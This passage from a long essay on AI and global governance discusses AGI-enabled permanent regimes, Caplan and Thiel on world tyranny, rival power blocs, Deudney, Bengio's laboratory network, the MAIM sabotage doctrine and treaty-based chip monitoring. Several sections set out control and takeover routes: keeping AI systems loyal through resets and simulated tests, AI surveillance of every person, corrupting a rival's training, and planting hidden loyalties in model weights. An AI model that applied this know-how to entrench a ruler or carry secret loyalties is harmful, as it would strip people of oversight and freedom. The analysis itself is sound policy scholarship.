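Caplan's totalitarians still depended on human officials and heirs. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines whether AI could remove that dependence. It argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

The paper lists four reasons why past governments have not lasted: foreigners intervened, leaders aged and died, new technologies changed what people valued, and insiders rebelled. A world government would remove the first reason even without AI. The paper argues that AI could remove the other three.

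A ruler would first have to preserve his goals. Today he can leave a constitution or a holy book, but later readers will disagree about how it applies to situations he never imagined. With AGI, he could spend years teaching a system what he wanted and then store it, so that his successors could ask it about each new case. The system could last because digital information can be copied exactly and checked. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of corruption, independent of the others. If the regime trusts the majority of its copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. The regime could keep its copies on different continents to guard against fires and earthquakes.

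Something would then have to act on those goals. Loyal AI systems could do so in place of the soldiers, workers and officials on whom rulers have depended. This also answers Kant's objection that laws weaken over large territories. Finnveden et al. point out that China already governs close to a fifth of humanity, and they see no fundamental barrier to administering the rest.

Loyal AI systems might become less loyal as they learned about the world, and the paper suggests several ways a regime could prevent this. It could regularly reset the systems in use to a version it had tested. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, describe the situation differently to each, and compare their answers. It could also run copies through simulated crises to see whether they stayed loyal. If a philosophical argument kept changing the systems' views, a sufficiently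 cautious regime could ban its study.

Finally, the regime would have to prevent human resistance. In an extreme case, it could assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and there was only enough of it to run a few million such systems, but AI was expected to make computing much more plentiful and society much richer. Caplan had doubted that better surveillance would make a totalitarian regime last longer, because terror already kept ordinary people quiet and the real danger to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worried more about brain scans that could find those sceptics. If its officials were AI systems, a regime might be able to inspect their thinking directly, without brain scans.

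Neither paper settles how important succession is. Caplan thought it was the main weakness of the communist regimes. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Both could be right if most dictators lose power before they grow old and Stalin and Mao were exceptions. AI would then help most dictators more by replacing the colleagues and soldiers who might turn on them than by solving the problem of succession. A dictator who already controlled those people, as Stalin did, would gain more from an AI successor that never died or changed its goals.

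The paper argues that all this is feasible but says little about how likely anyone is to do it. It expresses more confidence that AI could store goals and defend a dominant regime than that anyone could keep an AI system's goals stable. Nobody had solved alignment when the paper was written. It predicts that a regime without competitors could take its time over the problem and accept slow, expensive methods, and that the regime would need only human-level AI. But if a ruler relied on AI before solving alignment, the ruler's goals might not last.

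A ruler who wanted a permanent regime could start with measures that would keep it safe for a few decades and use that time to develop better ones. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will begin within ten years at more than one in three, and expects that many new ways of making power last would quickly follow. Caplan was thinking about centuries of gradual unification, but on Forethought's timetable, people might have to decide who controls a world authority before they had much experience of running one.

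### Whether a democratic federation would be different

Most supporters of world government want a democratic federation with limited powers, and nobody is proposing a totalitarian one. Caplan's historical examples provide little evidence about how such a federation would behave, because the regimes he cites were totalitarian from the start or became so under leaders who wanted it. Kant's warning applies even less, since he was describing an empire that had absorbed its neighbours.

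Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied in a footnote that any world government would begin democratically but would have at least a modest chance of later becoming totalitarian, with nothing outside it to serve as a safety valve.

The reply depends on how modest the chance is. Somin thinks constitutional limits would help, but has only moderate confidence in them. He points out that central governments have gained power over time in the United States, Canada and Australia, and that emergencies often break constitutional safeguards. These cases are good evidence that a world federation would acquire powers its founders had not intended, but much weaker evidence that it would become a tyranny, since none of the three countries has become a dictatorship.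 The comparison is limited because all three federations developed alongside other free countries and relied on human soldiers and officials.

AI could also help to protect a federation. *AGI and Lock-in* considers institutions that resist all changes except those their founders approve, such as changes brought about by elections. AI systems that refused to serve a president who had lost an election would make a federation safer than any human army could. But the people who write the systems' instructions could favour themselves, and a mistake in the instructions could become as permanent as a tyranny. The risk of a small group capturing the federation would therefore depend heavily on who controlled the instructions at the start.

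### Whether the danger comes from dominance

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument applies to any institution with uncontested military and economic dominance and as many loyal AI systems as it needs, whether or not it is legally a world government. The president of Verrin would have had both after his neighbours accepted his terms, even though their states still legally existed. If AI can make a dominant regime permanent, a single dominant state is as dangerous as a world government. It may be more dangerous than a democratic federation, because most of the people under its power would never have had a vote.

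Bostrom had suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the world. Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that the first country to make the breakthrough could keep its monopoly long enough. His argument against world government relies on this claim more than its place in a footnote suggests. If he was right, a permanent global tyranny would mainly come about through unification by consent, and people could avoid it by refusing to unite. But if he was wrong, a single country could still subjugate the world after they refused, and there might be no other authority able to stop it.

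When several states have similar power, a dictator in one of them might use AI to make his rule permanent at home. Foreign prosperity would no longer weaken his rule in the way Caplan described, because the regime would rely on machines instead of officials who could become disillusioned after a visit abroad, and no Gorbachev would rise through the ranks. But the other states could still shelter people who escaped, overtake the regime if it stagnated, and stop it from expanding. Unlike a tyranny over the whole world, such a regime could last indefinitely and still leave most of humanity free. This part of Caplan's case holds even if AI makes successors irrelevant.

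Somin argues that the precautionary principle should apply to political risks as well as environmental ones, so even a small chance of global totalitarianism should make people cautious. But the principle also applies to a world without a global authority if a small group might use AI to dominate it, so it isn't enough to show which option is safer.

### Thiel's warning

The investor Peter Thiel has brought a version of Caplan's fear to a much larger audience. In a June 2025 *New York Times* podcast interview, quoted by the journalist d'Ancona, Thiel said that people who talk about existential risks should also talk about the risk of a "one-world totalitarian state". He said the default political solution to all such risks is one-world governance, and named AI among the fears that could lead to it.

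Thiel makes the argument in Christian terms, casting a future world tyrant as the Antichrist. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, he said older stories never properly explained why everyone would submit to such a ruler. He thinks nuclear weapons explain it, because a tyrant can now win power by talking about Armageddon.

Thiel developed the idea in private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025 and later in print. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he casts climate activists and AI safety researchers as the Antichrist's unwitting "legionnaires", who help build treaties and regulations that a tyrant could later use. In July 2026, Thiel published an essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist". That month he also claimed that Pope Leo XIV's calls to regulate AI would slow American technology and so help China,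 according to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*.

Thiel has a financial interest in the conclusion. He co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis and surveillance software to governments, and he was an early backer of dozens of AI companies. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who might constrain his investments. Lichtenberg accepts that Thiel may be sincere, but complains that the theory makes it impossible to discuss AI regulation in good faith, since it makes anyone who supports regulation a servant of evil.

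A financial interest is a reason to check an argument, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. Caplan had published much the same warning in 2008. An article in the New Humanist notes that Thiel's investments made his warning about overregulation easy to dismiss, but treats the worry as serious because frightened democracies can adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms. It proposes that new AI laws be limited in scope, reversible, and open to public debate and legal challenge. It concludes that the European Union's AI Act meets this standard fairly well, although the Act has no expiry date that would force legislators to reconsider it.

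Thiel's argument is weakest where it treats such laws as steps towards a world tyranny. A regulation that elected governments can repeal doesn't give anyone an army, and it could lead to a totalitarian world state only after many further decisions that people could refuse to take. Caplan had the same fear as Thiel but drew a different lesson about technology. He wanted individuals to be free to use new inventions and governments to face heavy scrutiny when they used them. That rule would apply to the surveillance software Palantir sells to governments.

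## The case for rival regional blocs

Caplan counted on free countries to protect people under tyranny elsewhere. A free country with weak AI could not protect them for long if a stronger power chose to disable it. Some writers therefore want several centres of power to have AI of roughly equal strength, so that none can rule the rest. The centres might be superpowers and their allies, or regional blocs in which countries too small to keep up alone pool their chips, electricity and researchers.

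Rival blocs would need no founding treaty, since the world is already partly divided this way. *The Great Compression* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes the international order as breaking up into competing blocs and reports that Indonesia, Brazil, Turkey and Vietnam are trying to act as connectors between them. Countries that profit from dealing with every side have a reason not to join any single bloc, so middle powers may find it hard to form one of their own.

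### What a rival bloc can do

A rival bloc only weeks behind Verrin in AI might have stopped Verrin's president from extending his rule beyond Verrin. Resisting conquest is the most valuable thing a rival bloc can do, and it works even against a ruler who doesn't care what foreigners think of him.

A rival bloc can also withhold supplies from a usurper. Making advanced chips takes machinery and materials from several countries, so a bloc that controls one stage of production can refuse to sell to him. An embargo would hurt him slowly, since he would still have his old chips, and perhaps not at all if his country had prepared for it. Blocs that distrust each other prepare for embargoes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, urge the United States to manufacture its own high-end AI chips so that a crisis over Taiwan cannot cut off its supply. Making everything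 it needed would make a bloc hard to conquer, but it would also protect a usurper there from an embargo.

A rival bloc could give people who flee a tyranny somewhere to go. From there, exiled politicians could keep an opposition alive, and engineers could explain how the regime's AI worked and whose orders it followed. The bloc would also show those who stayed behind that another way of life was possible, which was the effect Caplan cared about most. Both benefits depend on people or news crossing the border, and AI surveillance could make this much harder.

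None of this prevents a coup inside another bloc. A president who sends obedient machines to occupy parliament at night could finish before foreign governments had agreed on what was happening. Those governments have no police in his capital, no right to enter his data centres and no seat in his courts. They can threaten an embargo in advance, which might deter a cautious general, but such threats only work on plotters who expect to need foreign goods or goodwill.

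A rival bloc may even want the coup to succeed, if the elected government is hostile to it and the usurper would be friendly. In 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, partly out of fear that the country would drift towards the Soviet Union.

### Forty, thirty-five and twenty-five

If three blocs held 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the world's usable AI, military and industrial capacity, any two would outweigh the third. If the largest attacked the smallest, the middle bloc would have a selfish reason to help the victim, because it would probably be attacked next and the two together would outweigh the attacker by 60 to 40.

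The balance fails once one bloc has more than half of the total capacity. If the other two stood still, the largest would reach half when its capacity had grown from 40 to 60, equal to the other two combined. At an ordinary pace of economic growth, this would take years, and the others could see it coming. If the largest bloc's capacity doubled every six months, it would take about three and a half months. The case for blocs therefore depends on how far and how fast one developer or state could pull ahead.

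The balance also fails if two blocs collude. Suppose the larger two conquer the smallest and divide it in proportion to their strength. The largest now has about 53 per cent and its partner about 47, so the partner has helped to create a power stronger than itself. The partner would need 15 of the smallest bloc's 25 points to match the largest. A prudent government in the middle bloc would refuse the deal, but its leaders might accept if they were frightened, badly informed, or more concerned with staying in office than with their bloc's position. Two dictators could also collude without conquering anyone, by promising to help each other crush revolts.

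Half is only a rough threshold, because a bloc's strength also depends on which weapons it has. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish between an AI-enabled weapon that lets a state subdue others but leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and one that also neutralises their nuclear forces. A bloc with 25 per cent and nuclear missiles that nobody can find might be safe against the other 75. But if a bloc with 40 per cent learned to locate every submarine and intercept every missile, it might be able to rule the other 60.

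If a small group seizes the largest bloc from within, the shares are still 40, 35 and 25, and the other two blocs can still resist. If small groups then seize those blocs as well, the blocs remain as balanced as before, but nobody on Earth can remove their government.

### Orwell's three superstates

George Orwell described a world like this in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia have been at war for decades, in shifting alliances, and no two of them can defeat the third. Their rulers do not really want to win, because the war helps keep all three regimes in power. It uses up goods that might have made ordinary people comfortable and educated, and the constant danger makes it seem natural to hand all power to a small caste.

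In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Oceania's citizens are forbidden to learn foreign languages and almost never meet a foreigner, to keep them from discovering that foreigners are much like themselves. Each superstate produces what it needs, so an embargo would achieve little. A rival bloc can offer only protection from conquest, which benefits only the rulers.

Orwell's world is fictional, so it is not evidence of how often rivalry leads to tyranny, but it does show that a balance of power can last without protecting anyone's freedom. Rivalry can protect people from a seizure of power only if at least one bloc remains free and lets in outsiders and information about itself.

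That condition may be hard to meet. *The Great Compression* cites a 2026 count by the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that measures democracy. It found 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, with 72 per cent of the world's people living under autocratic rule. The preprint also cites Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, which recorded a twentieth consecutive year of decline in global freedom. These figures show that dividing the world into several powers would not by itself guarantee that one of them was free, though they don't show that competition between blocs caused the decline.

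### Deudney on anarchy and hierarchy

The American political scientist Daniel Deudney's theory of security explains why Orwell's world fails its inhabitants. According to Princeton University Press's summary of his book *Bounding Power*, he argues that security requires avoiding the extremes of both anarchy and hierarchy. Under anarchy, no authority stops armed groups from attacking each other, while under extreme hierarchy the authority that restrains everyone else is itself unrestrained. Protecting people from foreign armies may therefore increase the danger from their own government, and vice versa. Deudney adds that technology has widened the area over which people face this problem, from the ancient city to the whole planet.

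Deudney coined the word "negarchy" for an order in which the members restrain one another and nobody stands above them all. His example in *The Philadelphian system* (1995) is the American union between 1787 and 1861. The union was not a full state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate force and the member states kept their own militias, but those members were not fully independent countries either. Deudney quotes John Locke's remark that a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than a person exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men. A ruler with an automated army might not need to keep soldiers obedient, as Locke's commander did.

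The American example has two large faults. The union ended in a civil war, and while it lasted it protected slavery. By 1860, close to four million people were enslaved in states that neither other states nor the federal government could easily overrule. Restraints between governments did not protect people whose own government treated them as property. If AI blocs promised to leave each other's internal affairs alone, people within them could be similarly unprotected from their own governments.

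Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, recalls that the early advocates of a nuclear world state saw that it might become a despotism. They proposed many checks and balances, but none seemed strong enough to rely on. He prefers a union of states that members may leave and in which nobody, including the union itself, may keep nuclear weapons ready for use. He argues that nuclear weapons have made states fragile, and that fragile states need an arrangement that protects them from one another more than they need a larger state.

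Members of Deudney's union would also change their own constitutions in parallel, so that more than one authority in each country had to agree before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Ordinary rivalry includes no such rule. For AI, the equivalent might be that every bloc banned military systems that obeyed one person, and let the others check. A president could then no longer argue that the ban would leave his country slower or weaker than its enemies. But Deudney would create no general enforcer, so a bloc that secretly cheated would face only courts, exposure and whatever its rivals chose to do.

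Critics doubt that states could reach or keep such an arrangement. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, contrasts Deudney's union with the view that only a world state with real authority could prevent nuclear war. Inoguchi (2008), reviewing *Bounding Power*, asks how the world could reach Deudney's order without too much violence or too rigid a hierarchy, both of which it is meant to avoid. He also asks who would persuade nuclear states to give up their weapons. With AI, someone would have to persuade the leading bloc to accept limits while it was still ahead.

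So Deudney only partly supports the case for rival blocs, because a few dictatorships that threatened one another with AI weapons would suffer from both anarchy between them and hierarchy within them.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on the deep learning methods behind most modern AI, proposes in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that several democracies share power over AI. His main concern is rogue AI, meaning a powerful system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended it to. He thinks people may need safe AI that is at least as capable to defend themselves, and he worries about who would control it. If one democratic country had the most advanced systems and its democracy collapsed, he writes, all of humanity could be in danger.

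He proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, whose only task would be to defend humanity against rogue AI. Governments would provide most of the funding but would not run the laboratories, and the rules would forbid using the AI for military or economic dominance. The laboratories would share dangerous research with each other but keep it secret from everyone else. An umbrella organisation would set their standards and might pool some of their money and computing power. If one member country fell to a dictator, or one laboratory accidentally produced a rogue AI, the others could resist with comparable systems.

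The laboratories would stay roughly equal because they shared their results, whereas rival blocs would have to race to keep up with each other, and one bloc's secret breakthrough could leave the others behind. Bengio objects to commercial laboratories partly because a company that makes an important discovery has a strong incentive to keep it secret. He also recognises that governments might attach conditions to their funding, and wants them to negotiate it jointly so that no single government can demand an advantage.

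Sharing research would help the usurper in the case Bengio fears. After taking over one country, he could send police to its laboratory and acquire the whole network's latest research, although the other members would still have it too. To remain his equals, they would need enough chips in their own countries. If most of the pooled computing power were in the country he took over, they might have copies of the best model but too little hardware to run it. They would also need soldiers, weapons and money, which the laboratories would not supply.

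Bengio would share safety methods with non-democratic countries, but the laboratories would all be in democracies, so his network is closer to one well-designed bloc than to a balance between rivals. The network could make that bloc less likely to fall all at once. If a usurper took over one member country, its citizens would still be under the usurper's rule, although they would have better-armed allies abroad.

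### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of a company that supplies data for training AI) expect no such friendship between the leading powers. They think a state close to a monopoly on superintelligence would frighten its rivals, because it could dominate them if it kept control of its AI, and the AI might destroy everyone if it didn't. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. Each state knows this, so none should dare to seek a monopoly. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

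A worried state would begin by spying on the project. It could then recruit or blackmail insiders, or use hackers to corrupt the training process so that the finished AI performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station, and then fire missiles at the building. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. The builders could hide the data centre underground, but the paper estimates that this would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could sabotage the site during those extra years.

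The proposal includes measures to keep the standoff from turning into a war. States would tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions, and would build large data centres far from cities. They would also let inspectors check whether a site was being used to pursue superintelligence or to run an ordinary chatbot service. The inspectors might be AI systems that reported only whether a site was complying, so that they gave away no secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will give states time to agree on verification, and do not expect it to last for decades.

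They compare their "Multipolar Strategy" with a proposal for an American Manhattan Project, which would gather the country's best researchers in a desert compound to build superintelligence first. China could watch the compound by satellite and would have strong reason to attack it. They also reject a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and nobody would trust a promise they could not verify.

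*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, because a state under threat of sabotage has to slow down along with its rivals. But it expects deterrence to delay development at most, and warns that threats of sabotage could escalate into war. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, states could threaten each other only with missiles, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

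Rivals might also fail to notice a project in time. Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind "AI-Enabled Coups", told Gultasli in a 2026 interview (*Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*) that he found software improvements the most destabilising kind of AI progress. Everyone can see a new data centre going up, he said, but a company could greatly improve its algorithms on the chips it already had, and outsiders might not know. He thought this could compress ten years of progress into one. In the three-bloc example, the largest bloc could pass half before rivals monitoring its data centres noticed.

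Even if deterrence between states worked perfectly, it would not protect citizens from their own governments. A president who wanted robots to guard his palace and arrest his opponents would not need superintelligence, and foreign inspectors might accept his project because it would threaten nobody abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that AI surveillance might create an "unshakable totalitarian regime", but only as a danger of one state achieving a monopoly. Sabotage, moreover, is a poor remedy for a regime that doesn't threaten other states.

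The methods of sabotage could help someone take power. An insider who can alter a rival's training data or model weights to make its AI fail might also be able to make that AI secretly loyal to someone. A bloc that prepared for years to damage other countries' AI would acquire many of the skills it needed to plant hidden loyalties in the AI their armies use. Governments would also have to keep their most advanced projects secret to protect them from sabotage, which would make it harder for their own legislatures to find out whom the systems obeyed.

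### Europe, China and the bargain with subjects

History gives some reason to think rivalry between states makes rulers behave better. In his 2019 book *Escape from Rome*, the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe benefited because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire after it fell in the west. Competing states had to innovate to survive, and kings shared power with assemblies, towns and the Church. An inventor or heretic whom one ruler rejected could try another. Chinese dynasties repeatedly reunified their empire, so someone who lost the emperor's favour had fewer places to go.

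However, China was divided for centuries before its unification in 221 BCE. Robin Hanson's *Is World Government Inevitable?* quotes a history of imperial China that calls this the most vibrant period in the country's intellectual history, which supports Scheidel. But according to the same history, thinkers who used the freedom of that period to disagree about nearly everything else agreed that only a single ruler over the known world could end the constant wars.

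The end of China's Warring States period is also a problem for supporters of rival blocs. The winning state, Qin, had registered its population, conscripted its peasants and punished whole groups for the crimes of one member. Competition rewarded the government that controlled its people most thoroughly, and that government then conquered all the others within about ten years, ending a balance of power that had lasted for centuries.

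Similarly, the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war made the state in Europe, because rulers needed armies to survive and had to build tax offices and bureaucracies to fund those armies. He counted some 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Stronger neighbours had absorbed most of the others. The states that survived could tax, conscript and watch their people far more effectively than any medieval king.

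Scheidel and Tilly disagree less than this suggests, because Tilly also explained how war could strengthen subjects. Competition among European states made those states stronger, but it also made rulers depend on their subjects for money and soldiers. Because subjects could withhold both, a king had to bargain with them, and in return he might have to summon a parliament, respect property or eventually extend the vote.

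A ruler under foreign threat would still need a stronger state, but AI could let him build one without his subjects' consent if machines did the fighting and automated factories paid for them. The European evidence would then be a poor guide to how AI blocs would behave.

In 1787, Alexander Hamilton warned in the *Federalist* that if the American states did not unite, fear of one another would lead them to keep permanent armies. War, he wrote, tends to "increase the executive at the expense of the legislative authority". He thought Britain had kept its liberty partly because the sea protected it, so it did not need a large army at home. Blocs with AI would have less of this protection, since a cyberattack can cross an ocean as easily as a land border.

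### What nuclear rivalry did to governments

The economist Kaushik Basu argued in Mint in 2026 that countries showed restraint with nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union and later others acquired them, and that the same logic may apply to AI. He noted that atomic bombs have been used in war only while the United States had a monopoly on them. He therefore saw no reason for the United States to develop AI as fast as possible, even if it failed to reach an agreement with China.

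The evidence for this is thin. The United States dropped both bombs in August 1945, within a month of its first test and at the end of a war that had already killed tens of millions of people. It then kept its monopoly for four more years and did not use the bomb again. Fear of retaliation probably did restrain both superpowers later, but there was only one monopoly to compare that period with, and it was short. Basu's point is also about attacks on other countries rather than a small group seizing power. He thinks a handful of very rich people could realistically use AI to end democracy everywhere, and his remedy is a tax on extreme wealth.

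Within the nuclear states, however, power became more concentrated. The American scholar Elaine Scarry calls nuclear weapons "monarchic" because they let very few people kill very many. According to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she argues that they make it impossible for a population to take part in authorising an attack. The historian Garry Wills writes in *Bomb Power*, as quoted in a Carnegie Endowment review (2010), that the bomb created a national security state with "an apparatus of secrecy and executive control". Deudney counts this among the drawbacks of nuclear weapons, and says they have made states more despotic and less accountable.

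In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Sterre van Buuren, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, cites a 2010 study which found that the executive controls the use of nuclear weapons in every nuclear-armed state for which information is available. The usual justification is that missiles may arrive within minutes, so one person has to be able to order a reply before they land. But van Buuren points out that this applies only to retaliation. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union invaded western Europe. There would have been time to consult other people, so the United States did not have to leave that decision to the president alone.

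Rivalry is also not solely to blame. As van Buuren notes in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, every American president since 1945 has had sole legal authority to start a nuclear war, so presidents had this authority before the country had a nuclear rival. The weapon's destructive power and the habits of wartime secrecy came first, and competition with the Soviet Union then became a lasting reason to keep the arrangement.

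The same distinction would be useful for AI. A country might need automated defences that respond to a cyberattack in seconds, and could reasonably let them act without waiting for a committee. That need would not justify letting one person command the police robots, or letting a president change an army's instructions without telling the legislature. Leaders who want those powers are likely to describe all of them as necessary for national defence.

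Van Buuren also reports that some scholars think nuclear weapons helped democracies. In their view, by deterring invasion, the weapons spared democracies the huge conventional armies and incessant wars that might have turned them into military dictatorships. AI could bring a similar benefit by reducing the need to conscript people. But conscripts can refuse to fire on their neighbours, so a democracy that replaced them with AI would lose a protection it kept throughout the nuclear age.

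The nuclear comparison may also be falsely reassuring, because an army of obedient robots could arrest a judge or stop an impeachment vote, which nuclear weapons can't do. In 1974 Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and millions of people would be dead in 25 minutes. His control of the arsenal didn't help him against Congress and the courts, and he resigned that August.

### How competition affects control of AI

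Rivalry with China already shapes the argument over who should control American AI. In his 2026 interview, Davidson said that companies and governments are racing to build superintelligence and often cite China as the main justification. He partly shares the concern because he thinks it would be very dangerous for China to develop superintelligence while the West lagged behind. But he considers the race itself a major risk, and he would like democracies to prepare an agreement with China now in case they need to pause.

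Davidson also described how a race could lead a democracy to hand power to one person. He thinks technology and political crises might one day move about ten times faster than in the past. Taking a day to decide would then set a government back as much as taking ten days does now, and the obvious remedy would be to let a trusted leader decide alone. He calls this extremely dangerous. He would prefer to give AI advisers to parliaments and ministries, and to let AI systems negotiate draft agreements between governments, for human leaders to accept or reject.

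Davidson's most concrete example was about access. Anthropic, an American AI company, had held back its model Claude Mythos from wide release because it was exceptionally good at hacking, and the American government was considering further restrictions on such models. Davidson accepted that there were good reasons for this but pointed out that it could leave an enormously powerful technology in the hands of a few hundred or a few thousand people. The example is clearer evidence that safety concerns limit access than that rivalry does. If several blocs were racing, though, each would have another reason to keep its best models from the public, because anything it released would also reach its rivals.

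In *Liberty by Design* (2025), the programmer Jordan Fisher argues that the United States must treat competition with China as a matter of survival and modernise its government and armed forces. But he warns that if it automates the military and the executive without also strengthening the checks on them, Americans may never be free again. He wants Congress and the courts to have their own AI, powerful enough to inspect what the executive's systems are doing.

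His two aims conflict most sharply when time is short. A legislature that inspected every military system before the army used it would slow deployment, and a president could say that the delay was helping China. If it approved the systems first and inspected them later, it might discover a hidden loyalty only after the army depended on them. Rival blocs would put every legislature under the same pressure, and the one that inspected most carefully would have to trust that the delay would not leave its bloc too far behind.

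## The case for a treaty body with limited powers

A legislature that took time to inspect its army's AI would have less reason to fear falling behind rival countries if they had to accept the same limits. A treaty could set those limits without a world government. States would agree on rules for the most dangerous AI and pay a small organisation to check compliance, but they would keep the power to punish violators. The organisation would need engineers and inspectors, whereas Russell's single government would have needed all the world's major weapons.

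### Counting chips and watching data centres

Inspectors would start with chips, for reasons given in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can copy data, algorithms or model weights, but a chip is a physical object that somebody has to make, ship and plug in. Training a leading model often takes thousands of chips, in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. A handful of companies dominate several steps in chip production, so governments know which companies to start with when counting chips.

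An international registry would record each chip's owner and location. Cloud companies and AI developers would report how much computing they used for training, and inspectors would compare the reports with the registry and what they found on site. A company that had registered 50,000 chips but reported enough computing for only 10,000 would have to explain how it was using the other 40,000.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has turned these ideas into a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, mainly to stop misaligned AI from killing everyone. They also want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. A halt at that point would keep anyone plotting to seize power from exploiting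 an intelligence explosion.

The draft would ban any training run that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and could do smaller runs freely. These limits are strict enough that they would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times the maximum.

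Under the draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed given in the draft, they would have to run non-stop for two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster could hardly attempt a banned run. But it could reach 10^22 in about a week, so enforcing the rule on medium-sized runs would depend on informers and intelligence as well as on counting chips.

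Governments would also have to find the chips already sold. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, whistleblowers, spying and surprise inspections. They doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

The draft's most controversial proposal is to restrict research. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. States could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the draft calls morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. It proposes instead to ban research that makes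 training more efficient. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and inspectors could interview them.

### Who would decide and who would act

Under the draft, a technical body would run the inspections and keep a list of approved training methods. An Executive Council would oversee this body, appointing its director, setting its budget and approving surprise inspections. The Council would at first consist only of the United States and China. Both would have to agree before it took any new step, and either could veto a decision by the technical body.

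Scher and colleagues give the two countries this much power because no agreement would work without them. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both paused but let everyone else continue, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could disrupt the project by other means. The draft treats any unauthorised work above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accusers would not have to prove what the builders intended.

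A treaty could also turn these steps into automatic penalties with fixed dates. For example, if a government refused to admit inspectors, chip exporters might have to stop deliveries within a day, banks might have to freeze its assets within a week, and the other states might have to meet at the end of the month to consider sabotage. This would save time, but it would commit those states to a confrontation they might regret, particularly if the inspectors had made a mistake.

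If Verrin had signed such a treaty, its neighbours would have benefited more than its citizens, because its president might not have needed a banned model to control his robot infantry. The draft lets people keep using existing AI, and retraining an existing model to obey one man would probably take far fewer than the 10^23 operations the draft allows for such work. The longer states wait to sign, the more capable the models a usurper could legally keep will be. Scher and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, by more invasive means.

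### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot compel

The usual model for a treaty body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member without nuclear weapons must sign an inspection agreement with the agency. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, and install cameras and seals.

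For decades, nuclear inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while they were checking its declared sites. Most countries have since accepted an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit other places at short notice, but signing it is voluntary. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers admit inspectors only to sites they choose to offer.

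If a government refuses to admit inspectors, they cannot force their way in. The agency's 35-member board can declare that the country has broken its obligations, suspend technical help, and report the country to the Security Council. The agency has no troops and cannot close a reactor.

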